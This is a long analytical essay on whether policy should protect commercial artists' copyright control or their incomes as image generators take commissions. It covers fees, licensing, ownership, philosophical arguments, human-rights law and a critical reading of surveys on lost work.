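# Creators' rights or creators' incomes: what policy should protect when generative AI displaces commercial art

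## How commercial artists are paid and what copyright gives them

Commercial art is paid image-making for clients, employers or buyers of ready-made pictures. It includes illustration, graphic design, much of photography, and the concept art that film and game studios use to work out how their characters and places will look. Since 2022 the public has had access to image generators, AI systems that turn a written description into a finished picture in seconds and at very little cost. Some buyers now use them instead of hiring someone, as they used to. In a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, 58% of the about 600 members who responded said they had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

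A government that wants to help commercial artists has two broad choices. It can strengthen the control that copyright gives over existing images, so that AI developers must ask permission before using them, or it can support what artists earn, regardless of who owns the images. Both policies are meant to benefit artists, but whether a given artist gains from either depends on how that artist makes money and who owns the images.

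### Fees, licences, royalties and wages

Most freelance illustrators charge by the project, though day rates are often quoted. *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), a survey by Creative Boom, an online magazine for the creative industries, drew about 403 replies and put the median UK day rate at £350, with the middle half of answers between £280 and £450. That median is based on only 90 people's answers. Of the 342 who explained how they price their work, 174 charged by the project and just 41 by the day, so £350 is a rough guide to what a day's drawing is worth. A single job can pay no more than that. One illustrator quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* was getting around £450 per book cover fifteen years ago and is now offered £350, before the agent takes a share.

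A client who commissions an illustration normally needs a licence, which is permission to use the work, and often pays for it on top of the drawing fee. Clara Marcus of the agency Jacky Winter Group, interviewed for Creative Boom's *Top illustration agencies share their tips on negotiating contracts*, said the licence's price depends on the region where the client may use the image, for how long, in which media, and whether anyone else may use it too. The illustrator can later sell uses that the licence doesn't cover. Jon Cockley of another agency, Handsome Frank, described a cover licensed only for a British hardback. The book did well, and the illustrator collected further fees for the paperback and the audiobook, and then for the American, German, Spanish and Polish editions.

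A client who wants no limits on use has to pay to remove them. Marcus suggested charging 150 to 200% of the creation fee for a worldwide licence covering all media for all time, and 250 to 400% for the copyright itself. For a drawing with a creation fee of £1,000, the copyright would therefore sell for £2,500 to £4,000. These are an agent's asking prices, and many freelancers have no agent. An illustrator in the pricing survey agreed that full copyright roughly triples a fee, but said she often doesn't insist on this and charges much less than she should.

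Stock images are sold differently, through agencies that run online libraries of ready-made pictures. Photographers and illustrators upload their work, customers pay to download it, and the agency passes on a share. Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* sets that share at 33% for photographs and illustrations, so a contributor gets $0.99 an image from a customer who pays $29.99 a month for ten. For customers on the largest subscriptions, Adobe guarantees contributors a minimum of between $0.33 and $0.38 an image. Its competitor Shutterstock pays 15% to 40%, depending on the contributor's level, which rises with downloads and resets each January. On a $49 subscription for ten images, the contributor would get about $0.74 to $1.96 an image. Shutterstock's *Why am I still seeing $0.10 earnings at higher levels?* explains that some subscribers pay only $0.20 or $0.30 an image, so contributors at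 every level earn $0.10 on some downloads.

At such prices, artists can earn real money only through volume, but a larger supply of work can push prices down further. Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ* gives a market-wide fall in prices, caused by a growing supply of content, as one reason the company changed its pay structure in 2020, before image generators were any threat.

Salaried artists are much better off, at least in the United States. The official category closest to studio concept artists is "special effects artists and animators". For this group, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Special Effects Artists and Animators* reports median pay of $102,030 in 2025 and 51,900 jobs. According to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-1014.00*, the lowest-paid tenth earn $58,600 or less and the highest-paid tenth earn at least $177,110.

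CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, surveyed 1,451 British visual artists, including fine artists. CREATe's *New Report* (2024) put the median self-employed income at £12,500 a year for those whose main occupation was art. An illustrator charging £350 a day would bill that much in 36 days, which suggests that much of a freelance year is unpaid or spent on other work. After inflation, the median fell by 47.5% between 2010 and 2023. Most of those years came before image generators, and the lead researchers, Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, stressed the pandemic and Brexit as well as AI. However, a survey of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, summarised in The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025), found that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK and shrinking for part-timers. So when AI arrived, a minority of commercial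 artists made a decent living, and a great many were already close to giving up or taking a second job.

### What copyright covers

Copyright is automatic. As the British Copyright Council explains, a drawing has it from the moment somebody draws it, without registration. Under the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the owner then holds an "exclusive right" to do certain things with the work, above all to copy it. An exclusive right is essentially a right to refuse, and it has commercial value because the owner can charge others for permission.

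A copyright owner can refuse permission to use a particular image. Suppose an illustrator paints a fox in a yellow raincoat, in loose ink and watercolour, for the cover of a children's book. Others need a licence to reproduce that painting or a substantial part of it, but they may paint another fox in a raincoat, work in loose ink and watercolour, or imitate the illustrator's palette and line so closely that the results look like the same artist's work. This is because copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Guy Morrow of the University of Melbourne observes in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* (2026) that AI developers can exploit this distinction, since their models extract patterns from books, songs and pictures without reproducing them word for word or note for note.

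The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) notes that copyright does not protect a creator's style as a separate element, but that an imitation may sometimes be close enough to copy protected parts of a work. The lack of protection for style may be tolerable for a painter who sells paintings, but it is harder on illustrators, because clients are often paying for a recognisable style.

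### Who owns the picture

Copyright usually belongs first to the creator, the person who made the work, but it can pass to someone else later or belong to someone else from the start. Whoever holds it is called the *rightsholder*, and in commercial art that is very often a publisher, a studio or an agency.

Employment is the simplest route. In Britain, section 11 of the 1988 Act makes the employer the first owner of anything an employee creates in the course of the job, unless the two have agreed otherwise. Under the American doctrine of *work made for hire*, the employer rather than the artist is legally the author as well as the owner, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Made for Hire* explains.

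Freelancers start from a stronger position. The British government's guidance, *Ownership of copyright works* (2014), says that a commissioned artist owns the copyright unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. If the contract doesn't specify the client's rights, a court may find that the client has an implied licence, usually limited to the purpose of the commission. In the United States, a freelance commission is a work made for hire only if it belongs to one of nine listed kinds of work and both sides have signed an agreement expressly calling it one. The list includes contributions to a magazine, parts of a film, and pictures that illustrate another author's book. Logos and posters are not on the list, so a client who wants to own the copyright in one must get the artist to transfer it. An artist who transferred a copyright can in some circumstances take it back decades later, but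 the maker of a work made for hire cannot.

In practice, the contract determines which rights the artist keeps, and the client usually drafts it. Agents use "work for hire" loosely for any deal that gives the client ownership. Marcus warned illustrators that clauses permitting "derivative use" might let a client alter the artwork or even train an AI model on it, and now advises them to expressly forbid AI training in their contracts. An artist who signed a broad contract ten years ago had no reason to ask for such a ban.

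### How an image generator comes to compete

Developers train image generators on pictures paired with captions. In the widely used method called diffusion, the developer adds random noise to a picture, like static on an old television, and has the model predict what was added. The software compares the prediction with the true noise and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, known as weights, to improve the next prediction. After enough repetitions, the model can start from pure noise and a caption and remove the noise until a new picture is left. The developer of Stable Diffusion, one of the first popular generators, told the U.S. Copyright Office that it had trained on a filtered subset of two billion image-caption pairs. An artist can lose a job to a generated picture even if it doesn't resemble any of the training pictures. A cereal company looking for a cheerful fox will rarely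 care whether it looks like an existing one. The Office uses the term *market dilution* for what happens when a large volume of new material competes with human work of the same kind without copying any single piece. It thinks courts should count this harm when deciding whether training was lawful, but Meta, among others, told the Office that copyright law has never been concerned with this general kind of competition. Artists may feel the competition well before commissions stop, and the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* lists reduced fees and shorter deadlines among the effects that some already see.

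### Two goals and the tools for reaching them

Protecting artists' *rights* here means protecting control over the use of existing works. The policy succeeds if rightsholders can find out who is using their images, refuse, and get paid when they agree. Australia recently chose this approach. Its government has ruled out any copyright exemption for AI training and plans a binding national framework by early 2027. According to Morrow, this means developers will need a licence to train on copyrighted Australian work.

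Protecting artists' *incomes* means ensuring that people who make images for a living can still earn a living. Success is measured by their future earnings, regardless of who owned their past work. The money may be pay for new work or compensation for lost work. A grant can cover the rent of an illustrator whom nobody hires any more, but it does not provide her with new commissions.

Protecting creators' rights can fail to protect their incomes, because a generator does not need everybody's pictures. Researchers at Cornell trained a model called CommonCanvas on about 70 million images whose owners had released them under Creative Commons, a family of licences that grant permission to the public in advance. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, they reported results comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 using less than 3% as much data. An illustrator could exercise her rights in full by withholding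 all her pictures from such a model and still have to compete with it.

Lawmakers also have tools other than the right to refuse. A *remuneration right* entitles the creator to payment for a use she cannot prevent. An exclusive right would let the fox's illustrator turn a developer away or ask for £500. Under a remuneration right, the developer could train on the fox without asking, but would owe her a sum set by law or a negotiated tariff. A *levy* is a charge set by law on a product, a service or a firm's revenue, and the proceeds go to a defined group. Parliament might, for instance, take 1% of what companies earn from image generators. Who receives the money then depends on how Parliament defines the group. If it goes to rightsholders in proportion to the works they own, studios and picture libraries will collect much of it, while a levy for working artists would reach people who own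 no works. In either case, there are likely to be many recipients, each owed a small sum, so distribution often falls to a *collecting society*, a body that licenses works or gathers levies for many rightsholders.

### Four artists

Four invented artists will make it possible to compare one remedy with another.

The **freelance illustrator** lives in Britain and draws book covers and magazine pictures for about £350 a day. She keeps her copyrights and licenses each image for a stated use, so she could license her few hundred existing works to an AI developer or refuse to. But most of her income comes from new commissions.

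The **concept artist** has a salaried job at an American game studio and earns close to the median of $102,030. He has made thousands of drawings, some of them famous among players, and the studio owns them all. An AI developer that wants to train on them will deal with the studio. If his contract is typical, the studio can also train a model on them itself.

The **stock photographer** owns the copyright in 6,000 pictures and licenses them through Adobe and Shutterstock. If customers download 3,000 in a year, she earns $990 at Adobe's lowest minimum of 33 cents each, or $300 at Shutterstock's ten cents. She has by far the most works to license of the four, but each one earns very little.

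The **graduate** finished an illustration degree this summer. Under the British rules, he owns the copyright in his student drawings unless his university made him sign it over when he enrolled. He has never published the drawings or put them online, so no developer has trained on them, and none is likely to offer him a licence fee. He is looking for a first commission, probably one of the small, cheap jobs for which a client might now try an image generator instead.

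## Two complaints: work taken without consent and work lost to machines

Artists who object to image generators usually complain both that developers took their pictures without asking and that clients now use the software instead of hiring them. The European Parliament also raised both issues when it voted on generative AI on 10 March 2026, objecting to the use of creators' works without consent and to unfair competition from AI output, according to Sacem Luxembourg's *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026), a collecting society's leaflet on the vote. Parliament also endorsed licensing through collecting societies, which would partly address the complaint about consent. It is less clear whether licensing would help with lost work, because a model can replace an artist without having been trained on that artist's pictures.

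### Sorting the complaints

The cases differ in whether the people who made the training pictures agreed to their use, and in whether artists lose paid work to the model.

| | The model takes commissions | The model takes none |
|---|---|---|
| **The artists did not agree** | Both complaints hold | Only the complaint about consent holds |
| **The artists agreed, or the pictures were in the public domain** | Only the complaint about lost work holds | Neither complaint holds |

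Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy artist, has both complaints. Soon after the release of Stable Diffusion, users found that adding his name to a prompt produced high-quality fantasy scenes. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, reports that interest in commissioned work by Rutkowski and other artists fell as generators learned to imitate them. Goetze also reports that the developer disabled the use of Rutkowski's name only after he objected in public. If the developer had asked him first and paid him, he would have had no complaint about consent, but he might still have lost the same commissions.

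Developers can also use pictures without permission and displace nobody. Goetze notes that software linking pictures with words was originally meant to write image descriptions automatically. A developer could scrape the freelance illustrator's book covers to train a program that describes pictures to blind readers, and she would lose no work, though she might still think the developer should have asked.

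Pictures collected for a use that doesn't compete with artists can later be put to one that does. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled an index of nearly five billion captioned images from the web. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued it and lost. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) summarises the result as allowing non-profit research bodies to scrape works for AI training datasets. LAION does not compete for commissions. The developer of Stable Diffusion, which does compete, then trained it on subsets of LAION's data, and neither organisation asked the photographers for permission.

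In the opposite case, a model is trained entirely with permission but still displaces artists. CommonCanvas, the Cornell model trained on openly licensed pictures, suggests that such training is feasible for images, and in music it is already done commercially. *Labor not property* (Parker and Goldenfein, 2025) describes Eleven Music, whose developer signed deals with Merlin, which works mainly with independent record labels, and Kobalt, which represents a large share of chart songs. A composer of background music for advertisements can lose a job to Eleven Music as easily as to a model trained without permission. Of the four artists, the graduate can complain only of lost work, whichever model his clients use, because no developer has seen his drawings.

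The concept artist is harder to place, because his studio can license his drawings without asking him. Sometimes employers do ask, but give the worker little choice. According to Cory Doctorow, a novelist and activist, in an essay first published in May 2024, big game studios make voice actors begin every recording session by stating that they permit AI training on their voices, and the only alternative is to leave. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise a model as fully licensed even when many of the people whose work went into it never freely agreed. In the table, consent means the agreement of the person who made the picture, so the concept artist can have both complaints about such a model.

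Some artists separate the two complaints. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) analysed survey answers from 252 practising artists in the United States. The most common combination of answers was that AI threatened art workers, that it was still a positive development, and that the respondent would donate their own work for training. Only 18 people, about 7% of the sample, gave this combination, and the sample included many painters but just six illustrators. It would therefore be rash to attribute this view to commercial artists in general.

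### Consent and the right to refuse

Goetze, a philosopher at Cornell, examines what artists mean when they call AI art theft, and concludes that developers steal artists' labour. Artists can't mean theft as in an art heist, because they still have their pictures. Plagiarism fits some cases, but generators seldom reproduce a training picture closely, and a defender could blame immature users for the imitation of living artists' styles.

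The argument begins with John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who argued that people own themselves and therefore own their labour. When they work on something that is free for all to use, they mix their labour with it and so own the result. An illustrator therefore owns the picture she makes from stories, shapes and techniques that belong to nobody. On this view, a developer who trains a model on her picture without permission gains no right to it through that work, just as a baker gains no right to stolen grain by baking with it.

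An obvious objection is that illustrators learn by studying and copying other illustrators, and they hardly ever ask permission. If using someone's picture without permission is theft, then a great deal of art is theft, and if it isn't, developers seem to have done nothing wrong. Goetze replies that artists share pictures on the understanding that other people will enjoy and learn from them, and are generally glad when that happens. In Goetze's view, that understanding never covered copying billions of pictures to build a generator, so developers needed to ask. Goetze compares this with people who post personal details on Facebook to keep in touch with friends, and later discover that the company has used those details to target advertising.

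This is a good answer for pictures that artists posted before they had heard of image generators. Artists who have posted work since then have not agreed to scraping merely by knowing that developers do it, though that knowledge makes the answer look weaker in their case.

Doctorow would reject the comparison. He describes training as making temporary copies, measuring them and publishing the measurements, and he thinks nobody should need permission to count words or pixels. Researchers counted the words in Agatha Christie's novels, for example, and found evidence of her dementia in the shrinking vocabulary of the later ones. Doctorow also says the image generator Midjourney retains about one byte from each training picture, whereas a typical small web image has 300,000 bytes.

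Goetze can grant the point about bytes, since on the labour account it is wrong to use the picture at all, however little of it the model keeps. The Christie study is harder for that account to handle, because it too used an author's work without asking. Goetze could say that authors have always expected scholars to use their work, but not commercial image generators. That is plausible, but surely the generator is so unwelcome partly because it competes with the people whose pictures it was trained on. To that extent, the complaint about consent is persuasive because of the complaint about lost work.

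Even so, artists can object to scraping for reasons other than money. Karla Ortiz, an artist whom Goetze quotes, said of her scraped pictures, "It feels like my identity." Goetze connects this with Immanuel Kant's principle that people must not treat others merely as a means to their own ends. An illustrator might refuse, at any price, to let a company train on the drawings she made for her dying father. A monthly payment from a public fund would not answer her objection, and she would still object if she had retired and no longer wanted commissions.

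Many artists who ask for a right to refuse also want it as something to bargain with. ARIA's *Australia's creators are not a tech subsidy*, an open letter on the website of Australia's recording industry association, has more than 4,000 signatures from artists and industry organisations. The signatories reject the funds for creators that they say technology companies have proposed in place of permission, because the companies would decide what to pay and when, and could close a fund once it was no longer useful to them. They want the right to say yes or no, and payment when the answer is yes. Their argument makes a good deal of sense, because a developer that can lawfully use a picture for nothing has little reason to pay for it.

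The value of a right to refuse depends on how much the developer loses when an artist refuses. Suppose the illustrator owns 300 pictures and a developer wants to train on two billion. Her pictures are about one in seven million of the total, so the developer loses almost nothing if she withholds them. If it offers her £20 and she refuses, it will build the model anyway, and she will lose the £20 as well as the commissions. Every other artist can reason the same way, so they may all accept and together supply the pictures for a model that none of them wanted.

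Creators would do better to refuse as a group, and collecting societies exist partly for that purpose. But a group cannot charge more than it would cost the developer to manage without it, and openly licensed pictures keep that cost down. Licensing money now goes mainly to those who already have bargaining power. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from a European think tank, observes that where licensing happens at all, it is between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders.

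Creative businesses already depend on copyright for their revenue, as its defenders can point out and as Jensen (2026) did in a draft resolution for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. But that revenue does not guarantee pay for artists. Geiger, Scalzini and Bossi (2025) regard fair pay for authors as central to the purpose of copyright, but conclude that copyright has delivered it poorly since the beginning. British visual artists' incomes fell steeply after 2010, although their pictures were in copyright the whole time.

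### Labour and the case for incomes

Goetze's second argument does not depend on consent. It draws on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who held that an unequal distribution of income and opportunity is just only if it benefits those who have least. Goetze argues that image generators do the reverse, because they take opportunities from artists who were already badly off and enrich large technology companies. On this argument, the result would still be unjust if developers paid royalties for training, because generators work so fast and on such a scale that they would still crowd out human artists.

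This is hard to reconcile with a note in which Goetze accepts that a different kind of generator, trained on a smaller set of public-domain or permitted pictures, would avoid the ethical faults of the popular ones. Perhaps Goetze had in mind a system too weak to threaten anyone's living. If a model trained on such pictures were good enough to take artists' commissions, the Rawlsian argument would apply to it in full.

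Parker and Goldenfein, who teach law in Melbourne, think artists should not be fighting over property at all. Their essay is about music, but they hope its argument applies to the other arts. They object, among other things, that generators learn the features of styles and genres, which belong to everyone. They argue that musicians who demand payment when a model trains on their songs are claiming to own part of rock music as a genre. This seems overstated. Paying to copy a watercolour gives neither the developer nor the painter ownership of watercolour painting. Other people can still paint that way, and the developer could have used old pictures that are out of copyright.

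Their argument about who would receive the money is better. Nobody expects artists to negotiate individually with AI companies, so labels and licensing firms will do it for them. These intermediaries can also make AI rights a condition of any deal. Somebody then has to divide the fees, and each obvious method has strange results. Paying by number of works favours prolific artists over original ones. Paying by streaming figures would give the world's ten most-streamed artists around 36% of the fees. Among the four artists, paying by number of pictures would give the stock photographer, who has 6,000, twenty times as much as an illustrator with 300, even if the illustrator had lost far more work.

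They add that licence fees can never replace what artists lose, because companies build music generators to avoid paying royalties and would have no reason to build them if the fees came to as much. This argument is persuasive where a generator only replaces human work, but it assumes that the market stays the same size. A cheap generator might attract so many new customers that a small fee on each sale added up to a large sum. Even then, the money might not go to the people who had lost their jobs.

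Doctorow reaches a similar conclusion from the artist's side of the contract. He says a worker whose wages fall because of AI is no better off if her employer first sold her work to the AI company for training. The employer then gains twice, from the developer's payment and from lower wages. He and Rebecca Giblin, his co-author on an earlier book, compare giving artists new rights to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, which the bullies take too.

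Doctorow's historical example is sampling, which means building new songs from pieces of old ones. Early hip-hop musicians sampled without permission, and many of the musicians they sampled were poor and understandably furious. Over the following decades, licensing became the rule. Doctorow says a musician who wants to sample now usually has to sign with one of the three big labels on poor terms, then give up perhaps $500 of the advance for each licence. That money typically goes to a label rather than to the musician on the old record. He adds that copyright has grown stronger for forty years while creative workers' share of the proceeds has shrunk, but he gives no figures, and much else in those industries changed over the same period.

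Both essays propose that artists organise as workers. Parker and Goldenfein want artists to have the minimum standards that protect other labour, and cite the law professor Xiyin Tang, who regards intellectual property law as already an abusive kind of labour law. They would also make AI companies help fund a basic income for artists. Doctorow wants *sectoral bargaining*, in which a union negotiates with all the major employers in an industry at once, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023. He does not reject copyright altogether, and if legislators want to change the rules on training, he recommends collective licences that artists cannot sign away.

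Supporters of stronger copyright can fairly reply that labour law works best for people with employers. It could help the concept artist a good deal, but the freelance illustrator has dozens of clients and no employer, the stock photographer deals with two websites, and the graduate has nobody to bargain with. Doctorow himself says that sectoral bargaining is illegal in nearly every other labour market, so his remedy, like theirs, needs a new law.

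### The case for doing neither

Some people would protect neither artists' rights nor their incomes, because cheap pictures benefit the people who want them. Suppose a café owner would pay up to £40 for a drawing on her menu. She was never going to hire an illustrator at £350 a day, so when she uses a generator, she gains almost £40 and no artist loses anything. But when a publisher uses a generator instead of paying an illustrator £350 for a drawing, most of its gain is the illustrator's loss. The illustrator gets her day back, but that is worth much less to her if she can't find other paid work.

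If there are ten cafés for each lost commission, the cafés gain almost £400 in total. The publisher could give its £350 saving to the illustrator, and everybody would be at least as well off as before. This is a good reason to allow image generators, but it doesn't justify leaving the illustrator uncompensated. In practice, the publisher will keep the money unless a law or a contract makes it pay.

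*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, treats the choice over training data as a similar trade-off. Biga argues that easier access for developers reduces the direct benefits to data owners, and that no rule can maximise the benefits to both sides. He therefore asks whether strengthening creators' position is worth the growth a country would forgo. He favours the European Union's arrangement, under which developers may use works unless the rightsholder has opted out.

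The other argument for doing neither is that artists are not a special case. Machines have also displaced weavers and typesetters, and societies did not usually give those workers a veto over the machines. The game designer and critic Clarissou accuses online artists of thinking their minds are superior to other people's, and of defending private property when they complain of theft.

Goetze thinks that earlier machines took over dull, dirty and dangerous jobs, which it was arguably unfair to make anyone do, whereas image generators threaten one of the activities that make life worth living. This contrast is a little overstated, since many weavers and typesetters were proud of their trades, and commercial art includes drudgery such as photographing handshakes for stock libraries. Image generators also don't stop people from drawing, though they can take away the pay that lets them draw all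 day. Many other workers would also like to keep being paid for something they enjoy.

A better reason for treating artists differently is that their own work helped to build the models that replace them, whereas weavers' cloth was not used to build the power loom. But the same is true of translators, journalists and programmers, whose writing trained the models that now compete with them. *ARTificial* (2024), a Yale Law Journal essay, extends the point to the people who label pictures and moderate content for AI companies. Their labour also goes into the models, but copyright gives them no claim to payment for it. If contributing to a model entitles people to a share of the proceeds, then all these workers are entitled to one along with artists, but the graduate, who contributed nothing, is not.

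Doctorow accepts that artists are like other workers. He wants them to campaign for bargaining rights alongside fast-food cashiers and truck drivers, who are more numerous allies than film studios. He treats the objection as a reason to protect everybody. It does weaken the case for income schemes for artists alone, unless there is another reason to single them out. Parker and Goldenfein suggest one when they describe art as a collective good. But if the public should pay for art because it benefits from it, it should do so whether or not AI is displacing artists.

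### Authors' interests as a human right

Human-rights law may seem to give artists a special claim, contrary to the last argument. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a UN treaty, in force since 1976, that covers areas such as work, health and education. Its Article 15(1)(c) gives everyone the right to benefit from protection of the "moral and material interests" resulting from their scientific, literary or artistic works. No other trade has a similar clause. Britain is a party to the treaty, but the United States signed and never ratified it, so the concept artist cannot rely on it at home.

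In *General Comment No. 17* (2006), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights told governments not to equate copyright with the human right in Article 15(1)(c). An owner can sell or lose an intellectual property right, it pointed out, whereas a human right belongs to a person permanently. On the committee's reading, only human creators have this right, as individuals or in groups, and companies, including publishers, do not. The committee monitors the treaty, and its general comments are influential but not binding. Even the International Publishers Association's *Do copyright and human rights go together* concedes that copyright is "not per se a human right", though it calls copyright a tool that protects the human rights of authors and publishers.

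The committee also let governments protect authors' interests by means other than copyright, as long as the protection is effective. The material side of the right is meant to help authors reach an adequate standard of living, and a one-time payment can be enough. Governments must prevent unauthorised use of works that modern technology makes easy to copy, but the measures the committee listed include collective management of rights and laws that make users report and pay for what they use. The right therefore supports payment more clearly than it supports a veto. The moral side includes recognition as the author and protection against distortions that would harm the author's reputation, and training a model does not obviously infringe either.

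Elena Izyumenko, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, applied this distinction to AI in "A Human Right to AI Remuneration?", posted in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports that she criticizes a style of argument now popular in Brussels. The European Parliament's resolution of March 2026, for example, described widespread copyright violation by AI companies as a violation of creators' fundamental rights. Izyumenko agrees that creators should share in the value AI companies derive from their work. But publishers, record labels and film studios often hold the economic rights, so stronger copyright may enrich them without benefiting the people who made the works. She asks what creators' human rights require of a payment scheme beyond revenue for these intermediaries, and Rijo reports that she finds a weakness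 in each of the main proposals.

*Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (2024) derives a firmer duty from the same article. It argues that authors must receive adequate payment when companies use their works commercially, including for AI training, unless there is a strong justification for not paying. The paper proposes a remuneration right for human creators, so that payment would not depend on who owned the copyright.

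Such a right could matter a great deal to someone in the concept artist's position in a country that had ratified the treaty. He would count as the author of his drawings even though the studio owned them. His government might answer that his salary had already met the requirement, since the committee accepts one-time payments. His high salary also makes it hard to argue that he lacks an adequate standard of living. The freelance illustrator has a stronger case, because she earns less and the developer has paid her nothing.

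The article offers much less protection for lost commissions. The committee reads it as covering only interests that an author's works directly generate. If a client chooses a generator trained on public-domain pictures, the illustrator loses a job, but nobody has used her work. She would have to rely on other parts of the treaty, such as the right to earn a living by freely chosen work. The committee notes that those rights are closely linked to Article 15(1)(c), but they belong to everyone, so the graduate can claim no more under the treaty than anybody else looking for a first job.

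## How much paid art work AI has displaced

Governments have no count of commissions lost to AI, because clients who use an image generator have no reason to report the illustrator they would otherwise have hired. Trade associations and researchers have asked artists what they have lost. Economists have used records from online marketplaces to see whether image work shrank more than work that image generators can't do. Both approaches suggest the losses are real, but neither supports the largest figures campaigners use.

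### What illustrators report

In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey of 549 British illustrators, 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, compared with 32% in 2025. These figures come from 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's summary of a report in the British book-trade magazine The Bookseller. Among those who knew they had lost work and could say how much, more than half had lost at least £2,500 in the past twelve months, four in ten at least £5,000, and almost a quarter at least £10,000.

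The typical loss in that group was therefore between £2,500 and £5,000, or roughly seven to fourteen days' work at £350 a day. That equals 20% to 40% of the median of £12,500 a year that CREATe found for British visual artists. Doran's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives a higher average for 2025, £9,262 for each illustrator who lost work, but a few very large losses can pull an average well above what most people lost.

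The 46% is a share of illustrators, and the share of work lost could be much smaller. If every illustrator would normally get ten commissions a year, and clients gave a random 6% of all commissions to a generator instead, about 46% of illustrators would lose at least one job, although 94% of the work would remain. The question also seems to cover any job lost up to the date of the survey. If so, the share of illustrators would rise each year even if clients were switching at a steady pace.

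Illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group were much more likely to have lost work to AI: 60% had, against 36% of the rest. The survey doesn't explain the gap. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) point out that art may be a more accessible career for disabled people and for those who face discrimination from employers, because so much of it is done outside salaried jobs. If these artists depend more on small freelance commissions, they would also be more exposed to competition from image generators.

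The association warns in its report against blaming AI for all of this, since illustrators also face a weak economy and years of pressure on creative budgets. More than half of the respondents said their illustration income had fallen in the past year, so at least some of them lost income without knowingly losing a job to AI. CREATe also found a long decline in earnings since 2010 among illustrators, photographers and fine artists, which suggests causes that predate AI.

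### The photographers' billion pounds

Photographers report much larger losses. In the Association of Photographers' January 2026 survey, 58% of respondents reported losing work, the same share as a year earlier, but the average loss rose from £14,400 to £34,900. PetaPixel also reports a total loss of £1,012 million, but the roughly 600 members who replied cannot have lost nearly that much. If 58% of them lost £34,900 each, their combined loss was about £12 million.

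The total appears to be an estimate for every professional photographer in the country. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release for a joint campaign report, puts their number at about 50,000. If 58% of them, or 29,000 people, each lost £34,900, the total would be £1,012 million. This assumes that all photographers are as likely to have lost work as the members who replied, and lost as much. But most of the association's members work in advertising, design and editorial photography, as Doran told a meeting reported in London Freelance's *For the future of humanity*. Wedding photographers are less exposed to competition from image generators, because couples want pictures of their own wedding.

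A second total is hard to reconcile with the first. *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*, an article on the photography blog PhotoWorkout, puts the loss across the association's membership at £104.7 million, or £34,900 for each of 3,000 members. That would be right if £34,900 were the average for all members, including those who lost nothing, but the billion-pound total is based on it being the average for the 58% who lost work. If so, the membership's loss would be about £61 million, and even this is too high, because the 3,000 members include students, agents and photography courses.

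The reported 65% fall in the number of commissioned images that members licensed has a similar problem. PhotoWorkout gives averages of 10,500 images a person in 2025 and 4,800 in 2026, which is a fall of 54%. The 65% matches the fall in the totals, from about 1.8 million images to 628,000. Dividing these totals by the averages gives about 171 people in the first year and 131 in the second. So it looks as though the association added up the answers it received, and part of the fall came from fewer people answering.

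The press release also says that members' income is "down by 142%", but that figure is the rise in the average reported loss. Respondents' income rose by 10%. PhotoWorkout suggests that the surviving photographers took on more commercial work to make up for what they had lost. The photographers who replied in 2026 may also have been more successful than earlier respondents, with higher incomes and bigger commissions to lose. That would explain why the average loss more than doubled while the share of members losing work stayed the same.

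The survey is still good evidence that many members have lost commissions. Doran says that clients have asked some members to pitch against an AI proposal, and a photographer who loses such a pitch knows that the client chose AI. But the billion-pound figure is a guess about people who weren't surveyed.

### Who answers a survey

Illustrators who have lost work to AI have more reason than others to answer a ten-minute survey about it. The Association of Illustrators told potential respondents that it would use their answers in campaigning and in talks with government, though it also asked people unaffected by AI to reply. If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely to reply as those who hadn't, a true figure of 30% would show up as 46%, and a true figure of 19% would show up as the previous year's 32%. Even if both survey figures were too high, the rise would still be real, provided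 that similar people answered each time.

The photographers' survey leaves more room for error because four in five members did not reply. If none of those members had lost work, the true share of members who lost work would be about 12%, and if all of them had, it would be about 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone is not enough to determine the true share.

Surveys can also miss losses. Illustrators seldom learn why a client stopped hiring them, and those who have left the trade probably no longer read the association emails that would invite them to respond. A question about lost work would also miss graduates who have never had a commission, even if AI was the reason nobody hired them.

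Jiang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, screened their respondents more carefully. Between October 2025 and January 2026 they recruited 378 visual artists, 35 of them at an artists' convention or through artists they trusted, and the rest online. The online recruits had to show that they were professionals, for instance with a portfolio. Most of the artists lived in the United States, and only 14 lived in Britain. Some 61% reported disruption to their employment or business. AI had made jobs or clients less secure for 75%, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54% said it had reduced their income. Nearly all of the others were neutral on income, so many artists reported worse prospects but not, so far, lower income.

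Checking portfolios excludes impostors but doesn't make the sample representative. The researchers warn that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong negative views. Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work. In *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, May (2026) describes a survey by Envato, a company that sells stock images and design templates, in which 58% of 1,033 creatives used AI every day. The two surveys covered different occupations, but such a wide gap suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers find respondents.

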